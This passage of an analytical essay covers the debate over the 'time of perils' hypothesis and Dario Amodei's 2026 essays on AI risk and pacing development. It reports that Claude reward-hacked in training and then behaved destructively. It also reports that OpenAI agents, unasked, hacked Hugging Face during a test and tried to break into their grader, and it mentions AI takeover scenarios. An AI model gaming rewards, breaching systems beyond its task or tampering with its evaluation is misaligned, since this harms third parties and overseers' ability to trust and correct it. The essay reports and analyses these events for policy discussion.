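Rendall accepts that all of them would have to be eliminated permanently, and suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with no rivals might do this. He gives a 5 or 10% chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. In the worked example, if the fall to 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of happening and the risk otherwise stays at 1 in 6, removing this century's risk is worth about 59*v*. That value depends almost entirely on the 5%. When a reader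 asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said it was "just my subjective judgement".

Rethink Priorities breaks the AI version of the hypothesis, along with the moral case built on it, into 18 premises. They include the claims that misaligned AI is a serious threat, that AI with the right goals could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the resulting future would be good. If the premises were independent, the chance of all 18 being true would be about 15% if each were 90% likely, and under 2% if each were 80% likely. Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for individual premises and says that some may be unnecessary, but it considers a low overall probability reasonable, perhaps below 1%. Many of the premises would tend to be true or false together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent may give too low a result.

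Even if AI brought lasting safety, humanity might not have grown up. A system that kept every danger in check for millions of years would be the guardian that Ord says humanity lacks, and people could be safe under it without becoming any wiser. If the guardian also stopped them from ever changing course, the result might itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

### How small a chance would be enough

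The dispute has since turned to how probable the hypothesis needs to be. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a reply to another of Thorstad's papers. The post supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that humanity lasts long enough to achieve it. Together these reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² happy people.

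In an online discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis gives astronomical results "on many assumptions". The result depends on how much future centuries are worth. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching, after three centuries, a state so safe that humanity would survive another billion years on average. If every century is worth the same as ours, that chance adds only about 1.2*v* to the value of removing this century's risk. The value becomes astronomical only if future centuries are also worth vastly more than the present one, for example because trillions of people live on other worlds.

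Thorstad answered his critics in December 2025, in a blog post called *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He argues that anyone can name an unlikely future with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he says nobody should give it a 1% chance merely because it would be terrible. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis claims that the risk this century is perhaps 10 to 20%, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it is not obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

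Chappell replied below the post that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default and asking only the other side for arguments. Chappell found some of those assumptions implausible, including what he took to be Thorstad's view that people could not settle other star systems within two thousand years. He also noted that people sensibly insure against house fires even though they are unlikely.

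Thorstad is right that a probability needs reasons behind it, and Rendall and Chappell give few for their figures of 5% and 1%. But the carols are a poor comparison, because Shulman and Rendall describe ways in which the risk could fall, and nobody has described how the carols would come about. A figure as low as 10⁻¹⁵ would need strong reasons too. It is also much easier to believe that existential risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 than that humanity will survive for a billion years and fill the galaxy. In the worked example, a probability of 1% makes removing this century's risk worth about 13*v*. The danger of this period then matters far more than it does in the simple model, though the value is still far below what longtermists usually claim.

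## Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

Dario Amodei thinks the dangerous period is just beginning and may last only a few years, whereas Thorstad and his critics argue about risk over many centuries. Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes the Claude AI models, and on 26 January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it to readers of Fortune more for its remedies than for its warnings.

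Amodei starts *The Adolescence of Technology* with the question in the film *Contact* about how the aliens survived, and wishes he had their answer. He believes humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", because of powerful AI, which he defines as AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

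In January he thought such systems could be as little as one or two years away, but might take considerably longer. AI had improved steadily for a decade as developers gave it more computing power and training. It had also begun to speed up its own development. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but agreed that people should prepare for it.

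### Five risks

Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a head of state on national security when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He sees five risks and proposes defences against each.

- AI systems might act on harmful goals of their own. Companies should train good character into their models, study their inner workings and publish the misbehaviour they find, and laws should oblige every large developer to be as open.
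- Terrorists or lone attackers might use AI to make weapons, above all biological ones. Companies should block dangerous answers, governments should require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and researchers should work on faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air.
- A government or a company might use AI to seize power. Democracies should deny China advanced chips and use AI in their own defence, but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.
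- AI might put many people out of work and concentrate wealth in very few hands. Amodei wants better data on lost jobs, more philanthropy and, eventually, progressive taxation.
- A century of scientific progress squeezed into a decade might bring dangers that nobody has foreseen. He has least to offer here, beyond the hope that trustworthy AI will help people see them coming.

Amodei's argument about biological weapons is the essay's clearest example of power growing faster than judgment. Today, somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. The long training that gives people this ability also tends to filter out those who would misuse it. An AI that guides an untrained person through each step removes that filter. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling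 or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few disturbed people would have the patience for a project lasting months. He finds this flimsy protection, because one exception would be enough. If he is right, a few people could endanger humanity however prudent everyone else was, so the problem is missing safeguards more than immaturity. Anthropic's filters add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that companies will drop their filters to save money, since no law requires them.

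Amodei rejects both the view that AI cannot develop harmful goals and the view that it must. He relies on experiments with Claude. In one, researchers told the model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that cheating in training was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. The result is good evidence that training can go wrong in ways its designers do not expect, but weaker evidence about how often this will happen in more powerful systems, and Amodei gives no probability.

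### Who is the adolescent?

The title describes technology as adolescent, but in his first paragraph Amodei asks whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to use the new power. Commentators have applied the metaphor to both humanity and AI. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* compares humanity to a teenager who has just received the keys to a supercar. *Part I*, an article on the site Techstrong.ai, attributes the volatility and poor judgment of adolescence to the AI systems themselves. Lyall's *Anthropic's CEO says AI is growing up fast. Society isn't ready* compares Amodei to the worried parent of a teenager who is discovering their own strength.

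The essay supports both readings. Amodei mostly writes about humanity's test, but he describes AI training as a kind of upbringing. He compares Claude's constitution, the document of values Anthropic trains it on, to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. He also compares Claude to a child who learns virtue from characters in books.

Whether the metaphor's adolescent is AI or humanity affects who should be in charge. If AI is the adolescent, its developers are the parents, and the remedy is to raise it better. But the developers are part of humanity, so if humanity is the adolescent, they have no special claim to maturity. Both could be true, in which case an immature society is raising AI that will soon be stronger than it is.

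Amodei describes his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as the dream of "a civilization that had made it through to adulthood". In that future, AI has brought great advances in health, prosperity and peace. These benefits, like the safety that an AI guardian might provide, would not require people to become wiser. Amodei assumes that somebody applies the technology "with skill and compassion", but he says little about how people would acquire those qualities.

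### Years or centuries

Amodei does not mention Ord in the essay, its notes or its acknowledgements. Both draw on Sagan, which is enough to explain the resemblance. Ord expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, while Amodei writes of "the years in front of us". Ord worries about several technologies, while Amodei worries about AI and how it would affect the others. Ord calls for new institutions and virtues such as patience, and in 2026 he also proposed a moratorium on superintelligence. Amodei's essay recommends narrow rules, chip export controls and safety work inside companies. He fears that heavier regulation would provoke a backlash unless stronger evidence of danger came first.

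Much of the disagreement about remedies follows from the difference in timing. New civic virtues might take generations to spread, so they would help little in a crisis that arrives in 2028. But a few years' advantage in chips will hardly matter if the crisis takes a century.

Amodei goes further than Ord by calling AI the "hardest and final challenge" that a species faces. He gives no argument that AI is the final challenge, and his own examples count against it. One is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Existing life might be unable to digest these organisms, and in the worst case they could crowd it out. Scientists might learn to make mirror life whether or not AI turns out well. The AI version of the time of perils hypothesis is that trustworthy AI would prevent such disasters, and Amodei offers this only as a hope.

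The phrase comes from a passage in which Amodei imagines the same story unfolding on thousands of worlds, "as Sagan did in *Contact*". A species learns to use tools, survives industrialization and nuclear weapons, and then makes machines that think. The closest match in Sagan's work is a sequence in *Pale Blue Dot*, so Amodei may have named the wrong book. Sagan's ending left room for luck, while Amodei makes the outcome depend on "our character and our determination as a species". Yet he doubts that humanity can do much to limit the pace of AI.

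### Is AI unstoppable?

Amodei argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He says the recipe is simple, since powerful AI emerges almost by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. He thinks AI probably became inevitable when humans invented the transistor, and arguably when they learned to control fire.

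Even if somebody was bound to build powerful AI eventually, that would not mean it had to arrive in the 2020s. A simple method can still require hardware that few can supply. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck, and he expects that withholding them from China would set it back by a few years. Democracies could then "spend" this lead on building AI more carefully. So he describes a way to slow AI, though it is limited by the size of the lead and the willingness of Western companies to use it for safety.

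Amodei is also harder on other people's predictions than on his own. He dismisses the claim that AI will inevitably seek power as "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", but his case against slowing down also rests on incentives. He argues that AI is so valuable that no state or company will give it up. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of global restraint because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. Dictators presumably do not want to lose control of their own AI either, so they might accept limits if they came to believe in that danger, although verifying that rivals complied would still be hard.

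*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the way Amodei treats autocracies. It points out that authoritarian rule concerns a country's internal affairs and does not by itself make the country a threat to others. Amodei's essay contains the answer that any state that had powerful AI to itself could dominate the rest, as humans would in a war with mice. This is a good reason to fear a Chinese monopoly, but an equally good reason for other countries to fear an American one. Amodei partly accepts this, since he ranks democracies second on his list of those who might misuse AI to gain power.

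### Who is handing over the power?

"Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," Amodei writes, without saying who is handing it over. The omission is convenient for Anthropic, which is one of the companies handing over that power. An analysis of the essay's language, also titled *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), rewrites the passage so that corporations make the decisions. Quartz said the warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

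Mowshowitz found much to like in the essay but thought it ended by affirming Amodei's "commitment to racing". He also quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accused the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart argued that developers ought to show that their work will not destroy the world, but instead they demand definitive proof that it will before they change course.

Amodei also lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, though he calls this "somewhat awkward" to say as a chief executive. The companies control large data centres and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle manipulate. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

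Anthropic justifies building powerful AI by arguing that others would build it anyway, so developers who care about safety should be at the front. Lawfare quotes the company's description of this strategy as "a calculated bet." Any one company can make this argument honestly, but others would build powerful AI anyway partly because several companies act on the same argument. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, described the result in a post quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, he wrote, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

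The bet also assumes that Anthropic's presence makes AI safer without bringing it much closer. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still believes Anthropic has done more good than harm, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. That may be so, but Anthropic is partly responsible for the pace it treats as given.

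### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

Amodei changed his position within months. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

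His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

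His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He still thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. But he wrote that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In January he had thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so by his own estimates that delay could double the time available.

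In November Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. The complaint matters because whether Anthropic would stop depends on that belief.

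Meanwhile, OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A leading company can therefore halt its most advanced work when it sees a reason to. But both pauses were short, so neither tested whether OpenAI would accept falling behind a rival for a year.

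A longer slowdown would require the companies to act together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", ABC News reported. Agreeing on speed is harder, since competitors who jointly limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a waiver that would allow safety talks. In Europe, the companies would have nobody to ask for one, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Within a week of Amodei's essay, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow down. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, but a legislature could remove it.

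Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he insisted that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation affects which uses of a technology are profitable. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind it. This is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, though it does not make Amodei's reasons false. Such suspicion could also make an international agreement harder. In China, Fudan University published an analysis of Anthropic's calls for restraint that examined the company's commercial motives as well as its technical concerns.

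Anthropic itself has not visibly slowed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this estimate alongside Amodei's appeals. Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, though this did not commit the company to doing so. By early December 2026, the leading companies had publicly agreed that slowing down would be wise, but nobody had shown that they could do it together.

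In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. If they are right, hospitals, courts and employers will have a large influence on how AI comes into use, and the adolescence could last much longer than Amodei thinks.

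Amodei replied to a similar argument in January, writing that slow adoption would "merely buy us time". He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, partly because start-ups will displace firms that adapt too slowly. The next few years should show who is closer to the truth about jobs. Slow institutions offer much less protection against a biological attack, because the attacker need not wait for any organisation to change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. For dangers like these, Kapoor and his co-authors' call for a more resilient society may be more useful than their forecast, and it overlaps with Amodei's proposals for faster vaccines and cleaner air.
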